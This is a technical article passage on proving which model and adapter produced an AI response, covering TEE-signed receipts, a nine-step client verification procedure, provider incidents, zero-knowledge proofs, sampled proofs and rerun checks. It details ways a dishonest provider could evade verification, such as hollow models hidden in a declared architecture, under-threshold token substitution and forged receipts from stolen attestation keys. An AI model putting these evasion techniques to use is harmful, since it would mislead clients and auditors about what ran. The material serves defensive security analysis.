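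The half millisecond for hashing and signing comes from Duddu and He's measurements. *OpenPcc*'s timings suggest that it is about right. A SHA-512 hash took 3 microseconds, and a key exchange on the P-384 elliptic curve, which involves more arithmetic than an Ed25519 signature, took 378 microseconds. Confidential mode adds the same half millisecond to about 40 kernel submissions, and stock vLLM makes 185 in every step. The server signs after the last token, so the receipt does not directly affect TTFT. An operator that has already accepted the delay from confidential mode would save almost no time by leaving out receipts.

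These totals add figures from different machines and software versions, because none of the studies measured all the costs together. The closest is a Stanford prototype described in Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), which ran on an H100 with attestation and encrypted, signed messages and added just under 1% to latency. But the test used a 32-billion-parameter model and prompts of about 8,000 tokens, so fixed delays were a small share of the total time. Signing messages to protect a conversation is also simpler than recording which artifacts produced each answer. *OpenPcc* compared a complete confidential service with an ordinary one but issued no receipts. Duddu and He measured hashing, attestation and signing, but not a chat service under load.

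A combined test might reveal slowdowns missing from the budget. According to Asad and Grunseid, encrypting each GPU's transfers takes roughly one CPU core. Hashing a new adapter also occupies a core. If the two compete for CPU time, loading an adapter could slow down every response in progress. Asking a busy GPU for a new attestation report might also delay its other work. An operator could check for both by running the same traffic on an ordinary server and on a confidential one that signs receipts, while adapters change and tokens expire.

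## Checking a response as a client

A signed receipt protects only a client that checks it, and ordinary client software doesn't. Phala's *Verify a Response* warns that a standard OpenAI or Anthropic library pointed at Phala's gateway performs no verification, even though the gateway signs a receipt for every response. The customer has to add a verifying library or send traffic through a local proxy that verifies the responses.

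Before connecting, the client needs the following from somewhere other than the server: Intel's root certificate, the measurements of the server software it accepts, Nvidia's reference values for the GPU, and the expected manifest digest (D_A in the running example). It also needs to know exactly which bytes the operator hashes for each request and response.

### Nine checks, in order

The client makes the first five checks once per session, before it sends a prompt, and repeats them when the quote passes its age limit. If one fails, the client disconnects without sending the prompt.

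1. Verify the quote and the firmware status. The client follows the certificates from the quote's signature to Intel's root, then looks up whether Intel has revoked the platform or lists its firmware as out of date. If the signature is invalid, someone has forged or damaged the quote, and nothing in it counts as evidence. Outdated firmware is a different problem. The machine is genuine, but a published attack may work on it.
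2. Reject debug mode. A TDX quote contains a flag for debug mode, in which the host can read and change the VM's memory. Someone may simply have left a test setting on, but the client has to treat the machine as unprotected.
3. Compare the measurements with the reference values, including the registers that hold the application's measurement. A mismatch often means that the operator has installed a new version. A malicious version would look the same to the client, so it should stop until someone it trusts has reviewed the change.
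4. Check the GPU evidence. The GPU's report should have a valid Nvidia signature, approved firmware, confidential mode switched on and the client's nonce. If the check fails, the host may be able to change the weights on their way to the GPU. A report with the right nonce could still come from a GPU in another computer. The client therefore also relies on the VM's measured software to use only a GPU that it has verified itself.
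5. Check that the quote contains the receipt key. The client hashes the key together with the nonce and the other agreed fields, and compares the result with the report data. If they differ, the key could belong to any computer.

The other four checks apply to every response. The server has seen the prompt by then, so a failed check can only stop the client from using the answer.

6. Verify the receipt's signature with that key. A failure may mean that someone altered the receipt. It may also mean that the server restarted with a new key or that a router chose another replica, so the client can fetch a new quote and repeat the first five checks before it draws a conclusion. Once the signature verifies, the client confirms that the receipt contains the hash of the quote it checked and the same measurements.
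7. Match the nonce. A wrong nonce points to a replayed receipt or one made for another client. When a client uses one quote for a whole session, every receipt in that session contains the same nonce, so the client should also reject repeated receipt IDs.
8. Recompute the request and response hashes. If the request hash differs, the server may have answered something other than what the client sent, perhaps because a gateway added instructions. If only the response hash differs, someone may have edited the answer or cut it short on its way back. A proxy that merely reformats the JSON causes the same failures.
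9. Compare the manifest digest with the expected one. If every earlier check succeeded, a different digest means that software the client trusts recorded a different set of artifacts.

Tsyrulnikov requires a client to verify the receipt's signature before decoding any of the receipt's contents. This keeps an attacker's data away from the more complicated code that interprets the fields.

The draft also requires a verifier to state which of two results it reached. A program that checks only the receipt has verified a signed log entry. It may report that the response came from a TEE only if it has also verified the quote, the measurements and the receipt key. A user who sees only the word "verified" can't tell which checks the program ran.

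Some verification software skips essential steps. *Is private inference real yet?* reported in May 2026 that Phala's verifier library read tokens from Nvidia and Intel Trust Authority without checking their signatures, so it could not have detected a forged token.

Another example is *venice e2ee*, a third-party client for Venice, which resells access to models in TEEs. The client rejects debug mode, checks the nonce and confirms that the quote contains the server's key. By default, it does not check the quote's chain of signatures, the GPU evidence or the code measurements. An impostor could therefore pass by forging a quote that contains its own key. An optional add-on verifies the signatures, but the client cannot check the measurements because, according to its documentation, Venice has not published the expected values.

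### The example receipt with adapter A and adapter B

At 09:57 on 1 December 2026, a client sends the nonce c2f7081d to the example server and receives a quote whose hash is 8ea20b64. All five checks on the machine succeed. The client then sends its question, and the server responds at 10:00 using adapter A.

A minute later, the client asks the same question again, but a fault in the operator's routing selects adapter B. The measured software is unchanged and records the adapter it actually applied. The values below are invented, like those in the original receipt.

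| Check | Client's own value | First receipt | Second receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Receipt key from the quote | Valid | Valid |
| Hash of the quote | 8ea20b64 | 8ea20b64 | 8ea20b64 |
| Nonce | c2f7081d | c2f7081d | c2f7081d |
| Receipt ID | Must be new | 9b41c7e0, new | 53d8a6f2, new |
| Request hash | 40e8b91a | 40e8b91a | 40e8b91a |
| Response hash | d3165f7c, then 6ac21f08 | d3165f7c | 6ac21f08 |
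| Manifest digest | 7c19e5b3 (D_A) | 7c19e5b3 | 2ea6904f |
| Result | | Accept | Reject |

Both receipts contain the model name `support-8b` and the version `2026.11`, so a client that compared only those fields would accept both. The response hash in the second receipt is different because B produced a different answer, but it matches the text the client received, so the client can detect the error only by checking the manifest digest.

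To find out what changed, the client downloads the manifest the operator published under 2ea6904f, hashes it to confirm it is the right one, and compares it with the manifest for A. Only the entry for the adapter's matrices differs.

Suppose instead the operator served B on purpose and wanted to hide it. Editing the digest in the finished receipt would invalidate the signature. Server software that always wrote D_A would have a different measurement from the accepted software. If the operator signed the receipt on an ordinary computer, the quote would not contain the signing key. Reusing the first receipt would repeat its ID, and its response hash would match only if B had written exactly the same text as A. The operator's best chance would be a flaw in the accepted software, which none of these checks can find.

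A simpler version of the last check has caught a real substitution. According to *Is private inference real yet?*, a client program called hermes-agent compares the model name it requested from NEAR AI with the name the service reports. On 5 May 2026, this comparison showed that the service had silently substituted Qwen3.5-122B-A10B for DeepSeek-V3.1. The check worked because the service reported the replacement's real name. It would not detect a new adapter served under an old name.

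The same client accepts only exact, previously reviewed server configurations. Whenever NEAR AI changes one, the client refuses to connect until its maintainers have approved the new version. Strict measurement checks therefore cause outages unless someone reviews each update promptly.

### What current services let a client check

Four services illustrate what current products offer. Phala's gateway issues signed receipts. OpenGradient's *Verify Attestation* describes a web page for checking signed responses from its TEE gateway. Cohere documents the checks for its Model Vault Encrypted. sol pbc's journal app can send work to a model on confidential hardware, as *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) explains.

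| Service | Signed record of each response? | What the evidence identifies | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phala | Yes, with hashes of the request and response | The gateway's software, the model's name and the gateway's check of the model server | The client, with Phala's library or local proxy |
| OpenGradient | Yes, with hashes of the request and response | The gateway's enclave, by its registered key | The user's browser |
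| Cohere | An attestation certificate comes with each response | Firmware, kernel, inference software, container policy and GPU | The customer's proxy, with Nvidia for the GPU, or Intel Trust Authority |
| sol pbc | No, the evidence covers the session | The disk image the machine booted, and the GPU | The app on the user's device |

None of the four describes, in its documentation, a signed response record that contains a hash of the weights or adapter. A container image's hash does not identify the weights if the server loads them separately.

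Phala's procedure comes closest to the nine checks. Its client verifies a new quote from the gateway, connects only if the quote covers the gateway's TLS key, and later checks the receipt's signature and hashes. It then fetches the evidence behind the gateway's check of the model server and confirms that this check was valid at the time of the response. Phala's *Private Inference* advertises one receipt format for models from seven companies, including Phala itself.

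The format is common to all seven providers, but Phala notes that what a client can verify about the model server varies between them. Chutes, one of the seven providers, supplied neither GPU evidence nor a hash of its configuration when *Is private inference real yet?* tested it in May.

On OpenGradient's page, the user pastes in the signed fields, and the browser verifies them without uploading anything. The user can also compare the hashes with the actual request and response. A user who skips this optional step learns only that the enclave signed something, not whether it signed this text. The page accepts the enclave's public key from a blockchain registry and starts with the signature check, so the user relies on the registry for everything about the machine.

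Cohere publishes the measurements it expects as signed policies. On AMD machines, the customer's proxy installs a policy only after verifying a signature that ties it to an entry in Rekor, a public log. On Intel machines, the attestation token contains the name and hash of the policy that Intel applied. Customers can also ask for hardware-signed evidence that Intel's attestation service was running unmodified software. Cohere describes the certificate that comes with each response as proof of the policy, CPU, GPU and software. It doesn't mention a hash of the response text, and without one the certificate would be equally valid if attached to a different response.

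sol pbc's app relies least on outside services. It verifies the AMD and Nvidia evidence on the user's device and compares the measurements with values compiled into its open-source release. The company can't change what the app accepts without visibly releasing a new version to everyone. The server also signs a value derived from the live TLS session, which proves that the connection ends inside the machine the app has just verified.

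The model runs inside one fixed disk image, built from a public recipe that pins every input by its hash. If the weights are among those inputs, the boot measurement identifies them too. A session check is then nearly enough for the user's own purposes, because the service offers only one model and the server has no adapter. The user still has no signed record to show anyone else.

jer and extro also list what the app does not check. It doesn't consult AMD's list of revoked certificates, and it accepts three families of processor although the service uses only one. No outsider has yet rebuilt the image or audited the design. In November 2026 the company introduced an image that fixed two security flaws, but the old image stayed in service while users updated, and an up-to-date app would accept either. A successful measurement check shows that the software is on the client's list, which may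 include versions with known flaws.

### The Phala and Venice cases

Moore's *Three breaches, endless leaks* (November 2026) reported that canary tokens planted in two million prompts had exposed breaches at three AI providers. Canary tokens are fake secrets that reveal a leak when somebody uses them. OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers. It also took 125 endpoints off its list of those that promise to keep no data, some only as a precaution. According to Miller, Phala was apparently one of the three providers OpenRouter removed.

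Phala runs models only in TEEs, which should have kept an intruder from reading prompts, but Miller reports that the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. Phala has published a preliminary incident report and a detailed one. Citing the detailed report, Miller says the attacker also had to get through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which the TEE did not protect. OpenRouter is asking for assurances and further validation before it restores any endpoint to the no-data list.

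A client that demanded evidence from the server running the model would probably have rejected this server. If the bypass meant running outside the TEE, the server could not have produced a valid quote for itself. If the bypass was a setting in the measured software, the measurements would have differed from those of a production server. The debug check might have missed the bypass, because the debug flag describes the hardware's mode, and a developer version of an operating system can run with the flag off.

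In May, *Is private inference real yet?* had already found that every Phala-hosted model on a gateway called RedPill had started from a developer version of the operating system, which let the operator log in remotely. This may not have been the setting involved in November, but it was visible in the measurements, and a client that accepted only production images would have refused to connect.

Miller notes that most of Phala's traffic came through OpenRouter. A user who reached Phala that way with an ordinary client library ran none of the nine checks and relied on the companies in between to run them.

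Venice's encryption has a design flaw. Venice's app encrypts each prompt to a key held by an attested machine, and that machine encrypts the answer to a key supplied by the user. The user's key travels in a header outside the encrypted part of the request. Venice's own server rewrites this header on every request (Miller cites the company's developer guide, *TEE & E2EE Models*, for this). Anyone who controls that server could therefore replace the user's key with their own and read the answers.

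A researcher known as KTibow reported this flaw in November. Four volunteer reviews since March had missed it, including one by Miller and two by Juraj Bednar, who had built a tool for encrypting requests to Venice. Automated checks had also missed it. In the May results of *Is private inference real yet?*, a Venice model was the only one of 22 entries to pass all the automated checks required of it, although half of the entries returned no usable evidence.

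None of the nine checks would have exposed the flaw directly. The machine, its software and its keys could all be genuine. An insider could decrypt an answer and encrypt it again for the user without changing the text, so the response hash would match. If the insider also edited the answer, a receipt would reveal the change. The key replacement would be detectable only if the signed request hash covered the header that contains the user's key, or if the app put that key inside the encrypted request.

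The flaw threatened privacy more than provenance, but Venice's design also limits what a client can verify about provenance. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) explains that Venice's encryption ends at an attested router, not at the machine that runs the model. A client that verifies the router's quote has checked the software that forwards its prompt, but it needs separate evidence about the machine that answers.

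The attacker who broke into NEAR AI that month ran code inside the measured server software, so the quote and measurements would still have been correct.

### Checking receipts after the fact

An auditor who opens the example receipt in December 2027 can repeat most of the checks if someone has kept the necessary files. The receipt contains only a hash of the quote, so the client has to save the quote itself. The client should also save the certificates, firmware ratings and revocation lists it used to verify the quote, because the hash does not cover them and they change over time. It also needs to keep the manifest, the fields used to compute the report data, and the exact bytes of the request and response.

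The saved files still don't prove when the response was produced, because the time in the receipt comes from the server's clock and the nonce is evidence only to the client that chose it.

They also do not prove that the auditor has every receipt. AIR receipts are numbered within a session, and the example receipt is number 207. If an auditor receives numbers 205, 206, 207 and 209, number 208 is missing, perhaps because another customer has it. But the numbering starts again whenever the server restarts, so the auditor can't detect a gap at the end of a session. If the server produced 217 responses before a restart and the operator withholds the last ten receipts, the session appears to end at 207. A compromised server could also give its receipts false numbers. Tsyrulnikov warns that an unbroken sequence does not prove completeness.

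AIR provides receipts only for inferences that succeed, so an auditor investigating how often a service refused requests would need other records. Tsyrulnikov points to a separate Internet-Draft for recording refusals.

A public append-only log can supply part of what is missing. In SCITT, the IETF's framework for such logs, an independent service registers a signed statement and returns a proof that the log includes it. An AIR receipt lacks some fields the service needs, so the operator would have to wrap the receipt in another signed message.

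If the log registers the example receipt at 10:00:05, the auditor knows that the receipt existed by that time and that nobody forged it later with a stolen key. The auditor can also see the order in which the log registered receipts. But the log can't show when the model ran or whether there are receipts that nobody submitted.

Completeness therefore requires rules in addition to the log. Tsyrulnikov suggests mandatory submission, counters that only increase, a list of receipts for each session, or clients that insist on a proof of inclusion. The last option depends least on the operator. A client that rejects any response whose receipt is not in the log ensures that the log covers every response it accepts. However, the client has to wait for the log before using an answer, and its rule does not cover other customers' responses. An auditor could check those by comparing the number of logged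 receipts with the number of requests the operator billed.

Logs can also record software versions. Miller describes public logs that keep attestation evidence and code changes, so that outsiders can later check what ran on a given day. NEAR AI records changes to its server configurations on a public blockchain. If clients refuse any version missing from the log, an operator cannot secretly run a special version for one customer.

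The operator should not control the log. sol pbc currently holds all the keys that sign its public records, so it plans to add a log outside its control. Even an independent log shows only which version ran, and someone still has to find the flaws in that version. Four reviews covered the code that contained the flaw in Venice's encryption but missed it.

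## Evidence that does not depend on trusted hardware

Every receipt depends on the hardware's attestation keys. An operator that extracted the key from one genuine processor could forge receipts that pass all the client's checks.

TEE.fail showed in October 2025 that physical attacks on trusted hardware are practical. The attack recovered attestation keys from fully updated machines with Intel TDX, and secret keys from VMs protected by AMD SEV-SNP. With stolen processor keys, an attacker could also pass off an AI workload as running in GPU confidential mode when it had no such protection. Intel and AMD replied that they do not design these products to withstand physical attacks. Clients therefore also have to trust whoever controls physical access to the machine.

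According to *FlashProve-Next*, attestation works only on certain GPUs and not on other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. The alternatives are to prove mathematically that specific weights produced a response, or to have someone else rerun the model and compare the results.

### How FlashProve proves a response

FlashProve is an open-source prototype from Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that binds the provider to one exact set of weights. For each response, it produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the client verify that the committed weights produced the text without revealing anything else about them.

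An old test for matrix multiplication illustrates how a client can check a large computation without repeating it. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, X and Y, gives Z. Repeating the calculation would take about 69 billion multiplications. The client can instead choose a random vector r and check that

X(Yr) = Zr

which takes about 50 million. If both sides calculate with whole numbers modulo a large prime p, a wrong Z passes with a probability of at most 1/p, provided the client picks r after the provider has fixed Z.

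FlashProve's protocol also relies on random challenges, but it is far more elaborate because the client never sees the weights. The provider generates the challenges by hashing what it has already committed to, so it cannot choose convenient ones and the client need not take part. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that Anthropic expects the proofs to resist quantum computers because they rely on hash functions. The Ed25519 signatures on AIR receipts would not resist quantum computers.

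### The Llama 4 Maverick test

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Maverick uses about 17 billion of them for each token, and the proving work grows with that smaller number. The test machine had one H100 GPU, 24 CPU cores and about 290 GB of system memory.

Committing to the weights took about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. FlashProve then proved 111 tokens per second when it handled 24 requests of 1,024 tokens together. The batch took almost four minutes, so a client would receive the proof well after the text. With one request at a time, the speed fell to 17 tokens per second, or about a minute per request.

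Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that each 1,024-token proof was 18.78 MB, about 19,000 times the size of a 1 KB receipt. Checking a proof took 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads or 21 seconds on one. The client doesn't need a GPU or access to the weights, but has to download another 6.5 MB once per commitment.

Proving took 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference with vLLM, so an operator that wanted to prove every response would need that many GPUs for proofs for each GPU that serves users. FlashProve is still much faster than earlier work. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier system to prove output from Maverick needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve needs about nine seconds when it works in batches. Anthropic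 describes the work as "intermediate progress".

The prototype has several limits:

- Context. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request. The 1,600-token system prompt in the earlier caching example would already be too long.
- Arithmetic. The test used weights with 4 bits per number. *FlashProve-Next* objects that systems like FlashProve prove a whole-number version of the model, while production servers use floating-point arithmetic. The two can choose different tokens, especially in long texts, and an honest provider then can't prove the response it sent. Each failure also reveals a little about the model's hidden calculations.
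- Sampling. When a server picks tokens at random, adapter A could in principle have written almost any text that adapter B wrote. A useful proof must therefore also cover the random choices. The usual solution is for the provider to commit to a random seed that determines them.

The software could also contain mistakes. Anthropic used its model Claude to help build FlashProve, and wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The release includes a slow verifier written in Lean and a fast one in C++, which agreed on every test proof. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so someone still has to compare them. The program that generates proofs has no formal guarantees. A bug in it should not make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak information about the weights.

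### Checking random samples of the real computation

*FlashProve-Next*, by the independent researcher Liang Song, reduces the work by proving only randomly chosen parts of the computation. It also checks the server's own floating-point results, so the provider does not need a whole-number version of the model. The procedure has four steps:

1. The provider commits to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule, and to the rounding error that each operation may have.
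2. The server answers as usual while extra code records the inputs and outputs of each block of computation, such as one matrix multiplication. The provider then commits to the whole recording with a Merkle tree.
3. A hash of that commitment selects a random set of blocks and generated tokens. Blocks that cost more to compute are more likely to be selected.
4. For each selected block, the provider proves that the committed weights turn the recorded input into the recorded output, within the rounding allowance.

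Each check starts from inputs recorded in the same run, so rounding errors don't accumulate from layer to layer. In tests on five models, covering 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication and similar operations, the method rejected no honestly computed block.

If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, weighted by compute, then k random samples all miss it with probability (1 − σ)^k. By default, σ is 0.5 and the system takes 105 samples from each of three pools, 315 in total. If half the computation is wrong, the chance that 105 samples all miss it is 1 in 2^105. The chance has to be this small because a provider could privately discard a recording whose samples would expose the error and try again with a new random salt. The design allows for up to 2^64 attempts.

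With these thresholds, a dishonest provider can get just under half the computation wrong in every response, or replace just under half of the tokens, and its proofs will still pass. In a 128-token response, it could replace 63 tokens, and replacing even one might turn "safe" into "unsafe". Lowering both thresholds to 0.1 would still allow 12 replaced tokens, and would require 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

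Song chose the defaults to catch the ways providers are most likely to save money. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes every block wrong, and quantizing all the matrix multiplications makes at least 68% of the computation wrong. Replacing scattered tokens would save less, because the provider would have to keep both models in memory. But a provider that wants to change what a response says, rather than save money, could stay below the thresholds.

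The thresholds also affect whether a swapped adapter is detected. Adapters A and B change every attention and feed-forward matrix, so swapping them should make most blocks wrong. An adapter that changed only two or three layers could affect less than half of the computation and pass. The token check might also miss it, because that check starts from the model's recorded final state, which already includes the adapter's effect.

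Song also describes a trick that could skip about 70% of the work of processing a long prompt while counting as only about 4% wrong. The trick is not known to have been used in practice, and its effect on answer quality is unknown.

FlashProve-Next is less developed than FlashProve. It took 450 seconds of GPU time to prove a response from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, using 153 samples and a random seed from an outside party. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the prototype proved a narrower statement in 1.49 seconds, but the weights it checked were public.

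### A valid proof about a hollow model

A proof can show that a response came from the committed weights without showing that those weights are the large model the provider advertises. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) studies services that publish a model's architecture (the number and size of its layers) but keep its weights secret behind a commitment. It found that a provider can hide a small model inside the declared architecture of a large one.

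One method adds layers that do nothing. A transformer layer adds the results of two calculations to its input:

output = input + (attention result × W_O) + (feed-forward result × W_2)

If W_O and W_2 in a layer contain only zeros, the layer's output equals its input. A provider could declare 80 layers, set these matrices to zero in 48 of them, and run only the other 32.

The other method makes the model look wider. The provider duplicates each list of internal values and builds matrices that apply the same calculation to each copy. With two copies, each declared matrix has four times as many entries as the original, but the provider needs to compute only one copy. Normalisation steps still work because duplicating a list does not change its mean or variance.

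The proofs are valid in both cases, since the declared architecture with the committed weights does produce that response. The proof covers only the result, not how much work the provider did to get it, and Gong and colleagues stress that this is not a flaw in the mathematics. Cheating this way saves the most when the provider has to prove only the responses that an auditor selects, because otherwise proving would take far more computation than the cheating saves.

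The attack does not work against open weights, because a client can compute a commitment from the published files and compare the two. With secret weights, a client cannot check what the commitment represents, just as it cannot check a manifest digest that only the developer can explain. Independent tests can help, because a hollow model would perform like the small model it contains, and FlashProve lets an evaluator confirm that users get the same model the evaluator tested.

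### Running the model again and comparing

Statistical checks take much less computation than zero-knowledge proofs, but someone other than the provider has to run the same model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), which proposes one such check, estimates that zero-knowledge proofs take 100 to 10,000 times as much computation as generating the response.

TOPLOC checks a response by comparing the model's internal values. Every 32 tokens, the server takes the 128 largest values in the model's final internal state, because rounding affects these least, and packs them into 258 bytes. It does the same once for the prompt, so the evidence for a 128-token response takes about 1.3 KB. The verifier then runs the prompt and finished response through its own copy of the model and compares the values. This can be up to 100 times as fast as generating the response, because the verifier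 already has all the tokens and can process them together.

Ong and colleagues tested four models on 2,000 prompts. The check accepted every response when the verifier used the right model and rejected every response when the verifier used a different one. It also detected all three kinds of hidden prompt they tried, including one that told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement. The results held when the server and verifier used different GPUs or different attention software.

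TOPLOC also separated 32-bit from 16-bit arithmetic by a wide margin, as long as the verifier used 32 bits. One of its error measures never exceeded 180 for responses generated in 32-bit arithmetic and never fell below 27,892 for those generated in 16-bit. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic was small, and Ong and colleagues think this check may be reliable only if both sides use the same hardware and attention software.

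None of the four models was a fine-tuned copy of another, so the results do not show how well TOPLOC distinguishes two adapters on the same base model. A heavily trained adapter would probably change the internal values enough to fail the check, but a lightly trained one might not.

TOPLOC also can't show whether the model generated a text or only processed it as input. A provider could generate the response with a small model, run it once through the large model, and record the values the verifier expects. This would save money because processing a text costs much less than generating it.

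DiFR, a method from 2025, avoids this problem by having the verifier repeat the provider's token choices with the same random seed. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, and the provider chooses "yes" when a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.7. If rounding changes the verifier's probability to 0.6998, the two will disagree only 0.02% of the time. If the provider used a small model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.6, they would disagree 10% of the time. At that rate, a 128-token response would contain about 13 mismatches.

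*FlashProve-Next* points out that checks like TOPLOC and DiFR need a verifier with the weights, the full prompt and, to repeat the sampling, the seed. Clients of a secret model have only their own part of the prompt. Even with open weights, a client that can't run the model would have to trust someone else to do the check.

### Why the same model gives slightly different numbers

Both methods need some tolerance because GPUs round their results, and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in an order that depends on its type, the software version and how many requests it is handling.

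A dishonest provider can hide changes within the tolerance that honest servers need. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that a major update to GPU software libraries could change a model's internal values by 1% to 5%. A check loose enough to accept such an update might also accept an adapter with an equally small effect.

However, Cankaya found that most of this variation is predictable. Two runs gave bit-for-bit identical results when they used the same type of GPU, software, number format, division of work between GPUs and number of simultaneous requests. The content of the other requests made no difference. The only true randomness came from certain routines for integer-quantized weights, which add numbers in whatever order the GPU's threads finish.

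A server could therefore make its responses repeatable by recording its setup once and the number of simultaneous requests at each step. This adds about 128 whole numbers to the record of a 128-token response. The verifier can then require an exact match instead of allowing a tolerance, and a false record would usually cause a mismatch. The verifier also doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduced the results of four Nvidia GPU types on an ordinary CPU, mostly for individual parts of a 4-billion-parameter model but also for one complete pass through it.

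Another option is server software whose results do not depend on the number of simultaneous requests. Cankaya cites a 2025 version from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that reduced throughput by about 20%, while DeepSeek reports very little slowdown with its own version. Either way, the verifier still needs the weights and the full prompt.

### Receipts, proofs and reruns compared

The table assumes that the client has a trustworthy reference value for the model with adapter A.

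| Evidence | Whom or what the client must trust | What it establishes | Cost | Would a swap from adapter A to B show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed receipt | The chip makers, whoever has physical access to the machine, and the reviewers of the server's code | Known software recorded D_A for this response | Under 1 ms to sign, plus the slowdown from confidential mode | Yes, the digest changes |
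| FlashProve | The mathematics and the verifier program | The committed weights produced this text | 70 to 95 times the GPU time of inference | Yes, if the proof covers the adapter and the sampling |
| *FlashProve-Next* | The mathematics, the verifier program and the rounding allowances | At least about half the computation and half the tokens were right | 450 s of GPU time for a 0.6-billion-parameter model | Probably, unless the adapters change only a few layers |
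| TOPLOC or DiFR | Whoever reruns the model | The internal values or tokens are close to the expected ones | One fast pass through the model | Probably, unless the effect is as small as rounding |
| Exact rerun | Whoever reruns the model | The results match bit for bit | A rerun, plus a record of the server's setup and load | Yes, if the adapter changed any of the compared values |

With a proof, the client doesn't need to trust the server's code. If a flawed server forwarded the prompt to another model, its receipt could still contain D_A, but a proof would fail because the committed weights would not produce the text.

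An operator could sign a receipt for every response and let an auditor demand proofs for a few. The manifest would then have to include the proof system's commitment, so that both kinds of evidence refer to the same weights. At FlashProve's speed, proving one response in 1,000 would add 7% to 9.5% to the GPU time. At that rate, the auditor would check 100 of every 100,000 responses. If the operator had forged 5% of the receipts, the auditor would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one forgery. This works only if the auditor chooses at random after the responses have gone out and treats a missing proof as a failure. Clients would still have only the receipt for the other 99,900 responses.
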